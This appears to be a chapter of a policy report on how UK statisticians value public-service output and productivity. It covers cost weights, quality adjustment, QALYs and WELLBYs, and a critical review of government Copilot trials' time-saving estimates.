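Suppose a household used to receive £400 a month for rent and £350 in unemployment benefit, and now receives £750 of Universal Credit. Its weight in the index is 750 both before and after the change. If running its two old files cost £35 a month and running the new one costs £20, inputs fall while output stays the same, so productivity rises 75%. With cost weights, output would have fallen from 35 to 20, and productivity would not have changed.

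The simplest cases moved to Universal Credit first. Later claims more often included children, rent or disability, and cost more to process. If every claim counted the same, productivity would have seemed to fall as these later claims arrived. The UK Statistics Authority therefore adjusts the number of claims by the share that includes each entitlement, weighted by the entitlement's cash value.

Using the new method, the ONS estimates that productivity in benefits administration rose 10.6% in 2023, to 18.1% above its 2019 level. Both figures would have been zero under the old convention. The ONS attributes most of the 2023 gain to smaller inputs, probably because the service kept on fewer temporary staff, and it still classes the series as in development.

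Benefit weights also have faults. A £1,000 payment counts twice as much as a £500 one, though it may be no harder or more valuable to get right. A correct refusal seems to add nothing to measured output, because people who are refused Universal Credit aren't counted as claimants. The ONS also says that output grew in 2023 largely because people transferred from the older benefits. This is slightly odd, since a like-for-like transfer should leave output unchanged, but according to the review the old and new systems aren't always equivalent.

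Still, the method works fairly well for AI. The output of Universal Credit depends on how many households receive it and what they are entitled to. If an AI system took over half the processing, output would stay the same, inputs would fall, and the saving would show up as higher productivity.

### Equal weights for equivalent services

Benefit weights only work for services that pay out money. For others, the UK Statistics Authority recommends that statisticians consider equal cost weights when two services are worth the same but cost different amounts. Health statisticians already give an operation the same weight with or without an overnight stay, as long as the patients are alike. Otherwise a hospital's measured output would fall when it sent patients home the same day instead of keeping them overnight.

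AI could soon raise the same question in health care. The ONS counts NHS phone and website services along with visits to a family doctor, and weights each by its cost. Suppose an AI system on a website settles, for £2, a problem that would have taken a £40 appointment. Measured health output falls by £38 if the two services have separate weights, but is unchanged if they have equal weights. In the second case, the £38 saved is a productivity gain, or can be spent on another patient.

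Preventive services can save far more than they cost, so they need a different correction. The review proposes valuing some of them at the cost they avoid, which is the reduction in the chance that someone will need a later treatment, multiplied by the price of that treatment. If a £200 program lowers the chance of a £10,000 treatment by five percentage points, its weight becomes £500. An AI tool that found patients for such a program would then add more to output than its own cost.

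### The case for keeping cost weights

Kuosmanen and Zhou want statisticians to stop valuing output at cost. They compare the practice to the Marxist labor theory of value and warn that it may encourage agencies to raise pay or favor expensive services. They prefer to estimate what people would pay for a service, either by surveying them or by inferring it from their behavior, as environmental economists do for clean air.

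Few statisticians defend cost weights as a good measure of value. The UK Statistics Authority admits that they "are not a strong metric", and Atkinson's review called them "the only feasible approach" for the time being. The arguments for them are mostly practical. Cost data are available, and they let statisticians use the same method across very different services. Diewert adds that official figures have to be objective and reproducible, but experts often can't agree on what a medical service is worth to patients. If statisticians could choose among several valuations of a school lesson, ministers would have a strong interest in which one they chose.

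The warning about pay is weaker, at least in Britain, because the ONS measures many inputs by staff numbers and removes pay inflation from most of the rest. An agency therefore can't raise its measured output just by paying everyone more. The warning about expensive services is stronger. With cost weights, an agency that moves work from people to cheaper AI can appear to do less, and its managers may hesitate to make that change if anyone judges them by that figure.

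The authority's review therefore keeps cost weights as the default. Statisticians may replace them only where strong evidence shows that another measure reflects value better, and they should first test the new method in an experimental series.

AI labor is one of the easier cases for such an exception. Statisticians can give equal weights to benefit decisions by caseworkers and by AI without working out what a decision is worth, as long as they establish that the two are equally good. They could begin by having experienced caseworkers review a sample of each without knowing which is which.

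## Valuing public output by its quality and results

Giving similar claims equal weight works only if the AI decides them as well as caseworkers do. If reviewers checked a sample of decisions and found that the AI got more wrong than caseworkers did, statisticians would have to decide how much to mark down its output, and officials would have to decide whether the cheaper decisions were still worth having.

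### Atkinson's principles

*The Atkinson review* (Atkinson, 2005), commissioned by the UK's National Statistician, set out nine principles for measuring public output, which the UK Statistics Authority reaffirmed in 2025. The most important one for AI is that statisticians should adjust output for quality, meaning the "attributable incremental contribution of the service to the outcome". A patient with a cold recovers whether or not she sees a doctor, so the doctor contributes almost nothing to her recovery. Likewise, a school should get credit only for what it added to a pupil's grades.

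Several of the other principles also apply to AI. A new measure of output has to cover the whole service and allow for changes in quality, and statisticians should check what productivity growth it implies. They should also look for independent evidence, because no single number captures productivity, and state their margins of error. Atkinson also held that public services become more valuable as a country gets richer. For example, a fire brigade that puts out as many fires as it did 30 years ago now protects more property.

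To adjust for quality, the ONS counts a service's outputs, builds an index of their quality, and adds the two growth rates:

growth in adjusted output = growth in quantity + growth in quality

If a service handles 2% more cases and its quality improves by 1%, its output rises 3%. The ONS weights quantity and quality equally because it has found no good evidence on whether society gains more from 1% more court cases or from 1% faster ones.

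That assumption is risky for AI, which can greatly increase quantity. Suppose a new AI system lets the invented benefits office decide 60,000 claims a year instead of 50,000, but the share of correct decisions falls from 95% to 86%. Quantity rises 20% and quality falls 9.5%, so adjusted output rises 10.5%. The office makes 4,100 more correct decisions (51,600 instead of 47,500) but 5,900 more wrong ones (8,400 instead of 2,500). If a wrong decision does more than about 70% as much harm as a correct one does good, the public is worse off even though the formula shows a gain.

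### From exam results to school output

The ONS starts its school adjustment by counting full-time pupils. It corrects the count for attendance and weights each stage of schooling by its cost, so primary schools get 42.2% of the weight and secondary schools 36.9%. The weighted count rose 1.4% in 2023.

Statisticians collect exam results. When teachers' assessments replaced exams during the pandemic, statisticians turned to the National Reference Test, a short test in English and maths that pupils at about 300 English schools take in their exam year. The test doesn't depend on teachers' grades, which may rise for reasons other than learning.

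A 16-year-old's grades reflect more than one year of teaching, so the ONS spreads each class's result equally over its five years of secondary school. If Aₜ is the result of the class that takes its exams in year t, the quality of secondary schooling in that year is

Qₜ = (Aₜ + Aₜ₊₁ + Aₜ₊₂ + Aₜ₊₃ + Aₜ₊₄)/5

because the pupils in school that year will take their exams then or over the next four years. Until those later results arrive, the ONS uses the ones it has and revises the figure afterward.

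The last step combines attainment with two smaller measures. One is pupils' well-being, meaning how they feel about school and schoolwork. The ONS gives it a weight of about 9%, roughly the share of school funding meant for deprived pupils, for lack of a better guide. The other is the gap in attainment between disadvantaged primary pupils and their classmates. In 2023 attainment improved while well-being declined, according to the ONS. Adjusting for all three measures raised output growth from 1.4% to 2.9%.

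This method would record the effect of an AI tutor in the wrong years. Suppose every secondary school gets a tutor in September 2026, and each year of using it adds one point to a class's final score, previously always 100. The class of 2027 scores 101, the class of 2028 scores 102, and the class of 2031, the first to have the tutor for all five years, scores 105. Schooling improved by 5% all at once in 2026–27, but the method gives 102 for 2025–26 and 103 for 2026–27. It spreads the gain over nine years and assigns two-fifths of it to years before the tutor arrived.

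The ONS had the opposite problem during the pandemic, when school closures lowered grades and its usual method would have attributed the drop to earlier teaching. It instead used averages from similar year groups for those earlier years. It could make a similar exception for an AI tutor, but it would first need to know how much the tutor had raised grades, which it can't tell from its own figures.

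The school adjustment also doesn't account for pupils' home circumstances. If parents bought AI tutors and grades rose, the improvement would count as school output. The ONS does better when it uses reoffending to adjust the output of prisons and probation. Since 2005 it has accounted for offenders' age, sex and criminal history, and it counts a new robbery about nine times as heavily as a new theft.

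Valuing schooling by pupils' later earnings would express its results in money, but it makes it harder to tell how much of those results is due to schools. The UK Statistics Authority points out that qualifications may raise pay partly because they reveal ability a pupil already had, and that some pupils gain them with the help of private tutors.

In 2019 the ONS estimated that the productivity of British public services fell 3.1% between 1997 and 2016 without adjusting for quality, but rose 4.0% with the adjustment. Patterson, reviewing progress on Atkinson's recommendations, reported that earlier, more general improvements in measuring output had added 5.1 percentage points to the measured growth of government output between 1995 and 2005.

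### The 2025 review and the new international rules

The equal weights for school years came from the National Statistician's review of 2025. Previously, the ONS credited 30% of a class's exam results to the final year and 2% to the year the children started school. The review also added exam results from further education and replaced a measure of bullying with the well-being measure. For courts, the UK Statistics Authority recommended changing the weights from equal to 60% for speed and 40% for reoffending.

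The review's most relevant change for AI was to adjust the output of benefits offices for fraud and error rates. An AI system that paid the wrong amounts would now lower measured output. But those rates come from checks on benefits that the government is already paying, so they wouldn't include people the system wrongly refused.

Since March 2026 the ONS has also adjusted the output of tax offices using the inverse of the tax gap, the difference between tax owed and tax collected. If the gap shrank from 5% of tax owed to 4.9%, this index would rise 2%, although the tax collected would rise only about 0.1%. An AI system that found slightly more unpaid tax could therefore appear to raise output a lot.

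None of these adjustments affects GDP yet. The 2008 edition of the United Nations' System of National Accounts, the international standard for calculating GDP, allows statisticians to adjust public service output for quality. European rules of 2010 rejected such adjustments because they made it hard to keep countries' figures comparable. Britain followed the European rules, so the ONS has kept the adjustments in its separate productivity figures. The UK Statistics Authority's *The Quality Adjustment of Public Services* (2023) proposed including them in GDP. This would change inflation-adjusted GDP but not GDP in current prices.

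A new edition of the rulebook followed in 2025 and was the subject of a resolution passed that June, the UN Economic and Social Council's *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025). How much the new edition requires is less clear than British plans suggest. In a draft of the chapter on volume measures, the United Nations told statisticians to prefer direct measures of services to individuals, such as schooling and medical treatment, "when feasible". The United Nations' *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation* records an agreement to add that experts should test such measures before they enter the accounts. The UK Statistics Authority nevertheless concluded that moving to the new edition obliges Britain to include quality adjustments in GDP. The ONS aims to have the new standards in place by 2030.

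### Years of health and years of wellbeing

A quality index shows that a service got better or worse, but not whether an improvement was worth its cost. Health economists have the most developed method for judging this, which measures health gains in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health. Patients describe their health in a questionnaire, and researchers use surveys of the public to convert the answers into a score, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as death. A treatment that raises a patient's score from 0.7 to 0.8 for ten years adds one QALY.

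The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England, compares a treatment's extra cost with the quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) it adds. For two decades it generally accepted treatments that cost less than £20,000–£30,000 per QALY. In December 2025 Britain agreed with the United States to raise that range to £25,000–£35,000, starting in April 2026.

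NICE's cost-effectiveness threshold is a decision about how much the health service will pay for a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), rather than a measure of what health is worth. *Methods for the Estimation of the NICE Cost Effectiveness Threshold* (Claxton et al., 2015) estimated that the service gained one QALY for about every £13,000 of additional spending. On that estimate, spending £1 million on a treatment that costs £30,000 per QALY gains about 33 QALYs, but cutting £1 million from other care to fund it loses about 77. HM Treasury values a QALY at £70,000 when officials compare policies across government. An AI project can pass or fail depending on which of these figures an analyst uses.

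QALYs also raise an ethical objection, because ten extra years of life count as ten QALYs for a person in full health but only six for a disabled person with a score of 0.6.

QALYs already inform decisions about AI. In January 2025, NICE allowed the health service to use four AI tools for detecting fractures while researchers gathered more evidence (*Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays in urgent care*). Its early modeling suggested that they could be cost-effective. Education has a similar unit, the year of ordinary schooling. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, a World Bank study of a six-week program in Nigeria, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) estimated that after-school lessons with an AI chatbot produced gains equal to 1.5 to 2 years of normal learning. The unit is small where pupils normally learn little in a year, so the gain may be less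 than it sounds.

The wellbeing year, or WELLBY, can measure the benefits of services that do little for health. It is a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. HM Treasury values it at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000.

Suppose an AI system cuts the wait for a benefit decision from eight weeks to one, and waiting lowers a claimant's life satisfaction by half a point. Each claimant gains 0.5 × 7/52, or 0.067 of a WELLBY, worth about £875. For 20,000 claimants that comes to £17.5 million, probably several times what it cost to decide their claims. If waiting lowers satisfaction by only 0.05 points, the value falls to £1.75 million. An effect that small is hard to distinguish from no effect in a survey, so the answer may depend mostly on a guess about its size. The method also assumes that raising one person's satisfaction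 from 3 to 4 is worth as much as raising another's from 7 to 8.

### What people would pay

Researchers can also ask people what they would pay for a service. These surveys describe a specific change, such as getting a benefit decision a month sooner, and ask whether the respondent would accept a given tax rise to get it. By varying the size of the tax rise across respondents, researchers can estimate the average value people place on the change.

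People often answer willingness-to-pay surveys as if they were giving to a good cause. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans what they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. If people respond to public services in the same way, they might offer as much for an AI system that prevents 200 wrong refusals as for one that prevents 20,000. Rich people can also afford to pay more, so their preferences count for more unless researchers correct for income.

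The marginal value of public funds compares what people would pay for a policy with what it costs the government once all its effects on taxes and spending are in:

MVPF = beneficiaries' willingness to pay/net cost to the government

*A Unified Welfare Analysis of Government Policies* (Hendren and Sprung-Keyser, 2020) estimates the benefits of 133 American policies per dollar of net cost to the government. Spending on the health and education of poor children produced more than $5 of benefit per dollar on average, and many of these programs paid for themselves through the taxes the children later paid. Programs for adults mostly produced between $0.50 and $2.

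For AI the ratio often works in reverse, because the government saves money and the public may bear a cost. The benefits office saved $2.16 million when it moved claims to AI. If the AI makes more mistakes than the caseworkers did, and claimants would pay $3.24 million to avoid the extra mistakes, then each dollar saved costs claimants $1.50. The switch is worthwhile only if the government can use that dollar to produce more than $1.50 of benefit elsewhere. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser's results suggest it might do so by spending the money on poor children.

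The ratio makes that choice explicit, which is its main advantage. But someone still has to find out what claimants would pay, and the results for children depend on forecasts of earnings and taxes decades ahead.

### Avoided costs and weights from law

Statisticians can value a preventive service by the cost it avoids. In the example from the last section, a £200 program that cuts the chance of a £10,000 treatment by five percentage points is worth £500. The UK Statistics Authority wants statisticians to fix in advance which treatment each program prevents, so that nobody can pick one that makes the program look more valuable. They would also need good evidence that the program causes the reduction.

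Avoided cost leaves out the benefit to the patient of not falling ill. In work for the 2025 review, the economist Martin Weale argued for adding the gain in QALYs. If each patient who falls ill loses two QALYs, cutting the probability of illness by five percentage points gains an average of 0.1 QALYs per patient, worth £3,000 at £30,000 per QALY. That is six times the avoided cost of £500. The authority accepted the reasoning but did not adopt the change, partly because adjusting only diabetes programs might draw money toward diabetes. AI could widen the gap between the two methods. If it halved the cost of the later treatment, the avoided cost would fall to £250, but the benefit to patients of staying well would not change.

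When a service has several aims, statisticians can take the weight of each from laws or inspection rules. For prisons, the ONS used the government's own rating system, which gives 37.5% to safety, 33.3% to preventing escapes and 29.2% to reducing reoffending. The ONS reasons that this system is the best available guide to what society wants because elected ministers set it.

Small differences in these weights can decide whether a project looks good. Suppose an AI system that chooses training courses for prisoners improves the reoffending measure by 6%, but running the courses takes officers off other duties and the safety measure worsens by 5%. The measured quality of prisons falls by 0.1% with the official weights but rises by 0.3% with equal weights. Ministers chose the official weights to rate prisons against one another, and probably nobody meant them to settle how much violence a fall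 in reoffending is worth.

### Borrowed market prices

If a private firm sells the same service or a similar one, its price measures what a government would save by canceling a contract with the firm, but not the value of the service to the public. Suppose a contractor charges $110 to decide a benefit claim. That price covers the contractor's wages, overheads and profit, and a wrong refusal costs as much to produce as a correct approval. Valuing each of the AI's decisions at $110 would therefore count wrong decisions as highly as correct ones.

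Fees have a similar weakness. The UK Statistics Authority has suggested that the ONS consider treating fees that cover the full cost of a service, such as passport fees, as equivalent to market prices. People choose to pay for passports, but they can't buy them from a competitor.

Some tests of AI use prices from freelance work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) uses 240 projects, together worth more than $140,000, that clients had paid freelancers to do, such as animations, architectural designs and data dashboards. AI systems attempt the same projects, and reviewers judge whether the results are at least as good as the freelancers' work. In October 2025 the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2, run at high effort, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

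The index is good evidence that AI can do a growing share of paid work to a professional standard, but its dollar values measure what it cost to have a person do that work. Suppose a freelancer charged $600 for a dashboard of claim waiting times, and an AI system can now make an equally good one for $20. Competition will push the price of such dashboards toward $20, but they will be just as useful to a benefits office as before. Neither price measures the dashboard's value to the public. It is worth nothing to claimants if no manager looks at it, but it may be worth millions if it leads a manager to clear a backlog.

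A freelance client at least judges the work and pays with its own money. A claimant does neither.

### One hospital, two verdicts

The choice of valuation method can reverse a decision about AI. In this invented example, a hospital can afford one of two AI systems, each costing £400,000 a year. One drafts 100,000 letters to patients, for which a typing agency would charge £8 each. The letters arrive a little sooner, and patients gain two QALYs in total. The other gives 20,000 X-rays a second reading, for which an outside firm would charge £10 each. It finds 150 fractures that staff would have missed, and prompt treatment gains each of those patients 0.15 QALYs.

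| Invented hospital | Letter writer | X-ray reader |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | £400,000 | £400,000 |
| Value at a contractor's price | £800,000 | £200,000 |
| QALYs gained | 2 | 22.5 |
| Value at £30,000 per QALY | £60,000 | £675,000 |

Only the letter writer passes when valued at the contractor's price, because it replaces more human work, and only the X-ray reader passes when valued in QALYs, because it does more for patients. The QALY result also depends on the value given to a QALY. At Claxton's £13,000, the X-ray reader is worth only £292,500 and fails too, while at HM Treasury's £70,000 it is worth almost £1.6 million.

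Which system the hospital should buy depends mostly on who was writing the letters. If the hospital paid an agency to write them and now cancels the contract, it has £800,000 to spend on other care. At £30,000 per QALY, that would gain about 27 QALYs, more than the X-ray reader does. If the hospital's own staff wrote the letters and they all stay on the payroll, the hospital doesn't save the £800,000. The letter writer is then worth only what the staff do with the time it frees.

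## Time saved in office trials of AI assistants

When an AI system takes over part of an office's work and the staff stay on the payroll, at first it saves only staff time. British departments have tried to measure how much, mostly in trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs that civil servants already use, such as Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. An official types a request, and Copilot drafts an email, summarizes a report or writes up a meeting, using any files the official has permission to open.

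Published estimates of time saved range from 12 to 43 minutes a day. Most of the gap probably comes from which staff the departments asked and how analysts used their answers, though Microsoft also changed Copilot somewhat between trials.

### How 26 minutes became 13 days

The best-known figure, 26 minutes saved per day, comes from a trial in late 2024 in which 12 government organizations gave Copilot to 20,000 staff for three months. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that 7,115 users filled in a survey toward the end of the trial, which asked how much time Copilot saved them on an average day. They chose a range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" up to "more than an hour". Analysts replaced each range with its midpoint, counted the top range as 60 minutes, and took the average. Nobody timed the work, and there was no comparison group.

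The average of 26 minutes appears more exact than the answers behind it, because users chose ranges and the average was calculated from the midpoints. If half the users had chosen "30 to 60 minutes" and the other half "5 to 10 minutes", the midpoints of 45 and 7.5 would also have averaged about 26.

Counting the top range as 60 minutes lowers the average, since everyone who chose it claimed more than that. The bottom range raises it, because users could not report that Copilot had slowed them down. An official who lost 20 minutes a day correcting bad drafts had to give the same answer as one who saved nothing. About 17% of users noticed no clear saving. If all of them had lost 20 minutes a day, the average would have been about 22 minutes instead of 26.

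The Government Digital Service then estimated that users could save 13 days over a full working year. A British civil servant typically works 37 hours a week, or 444 minutes a day, so saving 26 minutes a day saves 5.9% of working time, or 13 days over about 225 working days. The saving was publicly reported as nearly two weeks a year, which slightly understates it, because 13 working days is more than two and a half working weeks.

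The conversion also assumes that the saving recurs every working day. One of the 12 organizations, the Department for Business and Trade, published figures on how often its staff used the tool. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) reports that only about 30% of the department's license holders used Copilot on an average working day. If the 26-minute saving applies only to days when someone uses Copilot, the average license holder there would save about four days a year. Microsoft's dashboard also recorded an average of 72 Copilot actions per user over 63 working days, or just over one a day. At that rate, each action would have to save about 23 minutes to save 26 minutes a day. That is plausible for writing up a long meeting but not for an email.

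### Who answered

Only 2% of the people who answered the cross-government survey had never used Copilot, but about 20% of all license holders hadn't used it in the previous 30 days, according to the Government Digital Service. People who didn't use the tool were evidently less likely to answer the survey. If the inactive 20% saved no time and everyone else saved as much as the users who responded, the average time saved falls to about 21 minutes.

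The Department for Business and Trade's trial shows the same pattern more clearly, because about 70% of its 1,000 Copilot licenses went to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. The department asked all of them to keep a diary for a week and received 300 usable diaries, 82% of them from volunteers. About 35% of volunteers therefore sent in a usable diary, compared with about 18% of the randomly chosen staff. The department found no difference in satisfaction between the two groups and treated the diaries as representative, but that comparison includes only about 54 randomly chosen people, all of whom were willing to keep a diary.

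Users also had a reason to give high estimates of the time they saved. The Department for Work and Pensions surveyed its Copilot users in February 2025, when their licenses were due to end in March, and 77% were extremely interested in keeping them. The department's report, *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), acknowledges that wanting to keep the tool may have biased their answers about time.

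The Australian government's 2024 trial had similar trouble. Participants in the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA)'s *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Copilot for Microsoft 365* (2024) nominated themselves. The DTA's *Methodological limitations* explains that their mix of jobs and grades differed from that of the whole public service, that agencies started at different stages, and that several ran their own evaluations instead of joining the main one. The DTA calculated statistical significance where it could, but significance tests account for chance in random sampling, and this sample wasn't random.

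HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax office, avoided the volunteer problem by giving out 3,000 licenses at random across its roles. Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline* reports that participants saved 2–3% of their working week, after HMRC adjusted for uneven use and for who answered the survey. That is about 60 minutes a week, or 12 minutes a day, less than half the cross-government figure. Over a year it would be six days instead of 13. Users still estimated the savings themselves, so random allocation can't have removed any tendency to exaggerate.

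Savings are smaller still across the whole civil service, including staff who have no license. Civil Service World's *People Survey 2025* reports that only a quarter of respondents to the official staff survey of autumn 2025 said AI saved them at least an hour a week. A full-time official saving 26 minutes a day would save more than two hours a week.

### Comparing users with non-users

The Department for Work and Pensions was the first in Britain to publish a Copilot evaluation with a large comparison group. It gave 3,549 licenses to head office staff, mostly first come, first served, and none to staff in its job centers. It then surveyed all license holders and a sample of staff without licenses, matched by grade and business area, and got answers from 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users.

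In the survey, both groups reported how long they spent each day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information. This is better than asking users how much time they saved, which requires them to imagine a working day without Copilot. Analysts used the bottom of each range, so "15 to 30 minutes" counted as 15. They then used regression, which compares people with similar measured characteristics, to estimate how much less time the users spent.

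With no adjustment, users spent 10 minutes less than non-users. Adjusting for grade, gender, age, type of job and health only changed the difference to 11 minutes. Also adjusting for interest in AI raised it to 19 minutes, which became the headline figure. The department had chosen the full set of adjustments before it collected the data, so it didn't pick this version because it showed the biggest saving.

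Adjusting for interest in AI can make the estimate of time saved more accurate. Suppose that, without Copilot, staff who are keen on AI spend 60 minutes a day on writing and other staff spend 40, and that Copilot saves each user 20 minutes. If 90% of users are keen but only 40% of non-users are, users will average 38 minutes and non-users 48. The raw gap of 10 minutes is half the true saving, but comparing keen users with keen non-users gives the correct 20 minutes.

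The weakness is that the department asked about interest in AI after people had been using Copilot for months. Suppose an official who was never keen spent 40 minutes a day on writing both before and after she got Copilot. Because she likes the tool, she now remembers having always been interested in AI. The regression compares her with keen non-users, who spend 60 minutes, which makes it look as if Copilot saved her 20 minutes when it saved her none. The department mentions this risk, but its margin of error for the headline figure, 17 to 22 minutes, doesn't include it. Whether to adjust matters far more than that margin.

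The department describes the 19 minutes as a daily saving across eight tasks, but its outcome measure is the average time spent per task. The estimated savings range from 9 minutes a day on meeting notes to 26 on searching for information. They average 19 minutes and add up to 155, more than a third of the working day.

A saving of 155 minutes a day is hard to believe. When the same users estimated their total saving directly, 30% said more than an hour a day, 33% said 30 to 60 minutes, 27% said less than 30 minutes, and the rest reported none. These answers average about 37 minutes under the method the Government Digital Service used for its survey. Some people probably counted the same minutes twice, since searching for information and summarizing it can be one job. The comparison with non-users is good evidence that Copilot saved these staff some time, but neither 19 nor 155 minutes is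 a reliable estimate of their daily saving.

### Work done only because the tool exists

Copilot can also create work. An official who would not otherwise have illustrated a briefing may spend half an hour generating pictures for it with Copilot. If she thinks an illustrator would have needed three hours, she may report saving two and a half hours, even though she spent an extra half hour.

The diaries at the Department for Business and Trade were designed to catch this. For each task they did with Copilot, staff recorded how long it took, how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot, whether they used the result, and whether they would have done the task at all without a license. The analysts calculated

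time saved = expected time without Copilot − time taken with Copilot

unless the person had discarded the result or done the task only because of Copilot. In those cases the whole of the time taken counted as a loss, so the half hour spent on pictures became a saving of minus half an hour.

| Task | Hours saved per task, as first reported | Hours saved after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
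| Summarizing research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Meeting notes | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0.0 | −0.6 |

Multiplying each task's average by the number of times it appears in the diaries gives a total for the week. Before the correction, the total was about 1,400 hours saved, or 56 minutes per diary-keeper per working day. After the correction, it was about 610 hours, or 24 minutes. More than half of the apparent saving came from results that nobody used and tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. If the license holders who kept no diary saved nothing, the corrected saving is about seven minutes a day per license.

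The correction counts extra work as a loss even when the work turns out to be useful. An official who summarizes a report she would otherwise have skipped may give better advice because of it, but the formula includes only the time she spent. The formula is still right for judging how much time Copilot frees, because the extra work leaves her less time for other things.

The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity. Six colleagues who did similar jobs to trial participants, but had no Copilot licenses, hadn't noticed any improvement. This is weak evidence against Copilot, because six people is a very small sample and the evaluators collected little data on productivity, which wasn't a main aim of the study.

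In March 2025 survey data from 3,362 public workers in several countries, 79% of those who used AI said they felt more productive, and 29% said that more was now expected of them. These answers don't show whether their offices got more done.

### What happened to quality

Time saved on a document is worth less if the document is worse. The cross-government trial relied on users' opinions to judge quality too. Many said their work had improved, but policy staff told the Government Digital Service that Copilot struggled with nuance and conflicting sources.

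At the Department for Work and Pensions, 73% of users agreed that Copilot had improved the quality of their work. Users were also more satisfied with their own work than non-users were, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and adjusting for interest in AI did not change the gap. But the survey asked only the people who did the work, who may well be more satisfied with emails that read more smoothly even if the recipients don't find them clearer. The most convincing result is that 85% of users rated the accuracy of meeting notes as good or very good, because they had often been at the meeting and could check.

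The Department for Business and Trade had researchers watch and time 11 staff doing short invented tasks. Only some of the staff used Copilot. An analyst who didn't know who had used it then scored the results from 1 to 5 for accuracy and quality.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with | Accuracy without | Quality with | Quality without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
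| Writing an email | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| Making a slide | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Analyzing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Copilot users summarized reports in less than a third of the time and did it better. They made slides almost eight minutes faster, but the slides were so inaccurate that correcting them could easily take longer than the time saved. They worked more slowly in Excel and produced worse results.

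These sessions can also be used to check the diaries. Diary-keepers estimated that Copilot saved 0.6 hours on each data analysis, but the Copilot users in the sessions took over four minutes longer than the others. The saving on an email was 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes, in the diaries and 13 seconds in the sessions. The department concluded that bias had only a small effect on its estimates of time saved, because the sessions showed similar trends. That is too generous, since the results agreed well only for summaries. But the sessions can't show that the diaries were wrong either, because each group had only two or three people, and one skilled Excel user could have produced the gap in data analysis.

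Checking also takes time. Diary-keepers said that with Copilot they spent longer checking slides in 30% of cases and less time checking emails in 51%. About 22% of them had seen Copilot present false information as fact. Another 11% weren't sure, and they may be the more worrying group, because an unnoticed mistake takes up no time until someone relies on it.

### From estimate to policy

On December 22, 2025, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan gave Parliament a written answer, reproduced in *Public Sector* (Narayan, 2025), that presented the 26-minute figure as the result of a pilot with 20,000 people. The answer did not mention that the figure came from the 7,115 people who answered the survey, each of whom had guessed how much time they saved.

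On March 5, 2026, the chair of the Public Accounts Committee, the group of MPs that examines government spending, wrote to the Cabinet Office to ask how it had calculated the "curiously specific" figure (House of Commons, *AI efficiencies*, 2026). The chair, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, correctly assumed that it was an average of users' own estimates and warned that it might not represent the time actually saved. He also asked which tasks and groups of staff it covered.

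His larger question was whether the benefits would outweigh the costs of licenses, training, maintenance and cybersecurity. The trials provide little evidence on this. In the cross-government survey, 85% of users agreed that Copilot was good value for their organization, but users don't pay for it. The business department left value for money to a separate assessment. The permanent secretary of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2026) replied to the committee on March 23, and the committee published the reply in April.

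In one of the largest purchases, HMRC began giving out 32,000 Copilot licenses in October 2025 and planned to reach 50,000 in 2026, according to *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout* (Horton, 2025). The decision followed a pilot with a projected saving of two million hours a year. Spread over 50,000 licenses, this is 40 hours each, or about 11 minutes per working day, close to what HMRC's randomly chosen users reported. Each user first had to take a 90-minute course. For 50,000 users, this would take about 75,000 hours, less than 4% of one year's projected saving, so training would offset little of the saving if the projection is roughly right.

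The National Health Service in England went much further on weaker evidence. *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff* (Constantin, 2026) describes the rollout, which was under way in June 2026 and followed a 30,000-person trial that reported savings of 43 minutes a day. Office Watch's *Copilot Saves “43 Minutes a Day”?* reports that, according to a response to a Freedom of Information request, the figure came from 86 case studies put forward by participating organizations. The website, which covers Microsoft's software and is critical of the company's marketing, adds that the consulting firm Accenture wrote the evaluation and also sells Copilot rollouts.

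The same NHS evaluation contains estimates of 33 minutes a day and of four hours a month, which is about 12 minutes a day. Officials converted 43 minutes a day into five weeks a year, which assumes staff work all 260 weekdays, with no leave or public holidays. Over 225 days, the saving would be a little over four weeks.

| Trial | Source of the estimate | Minutes saved per day |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-government (Government Digital Service) | 7,115 users choosing a range | 26 |
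| Work and pensions (Department for Work and Pensions) | Its users' own estimates, with the cross-government method | about 37 |
| Work and pensions | Comparison of users with non-users | 10 to 19 per task |
| Business (Department for Business and Trade) | 300 diaries, corrected for wasted and extra work | about 24 |
| Tax (Collab365 Spaces) | Users with randomly allocated licenses, adjusted | about 12 |
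| Health service (Office Watch) | 86 nominated case studies | 43 |

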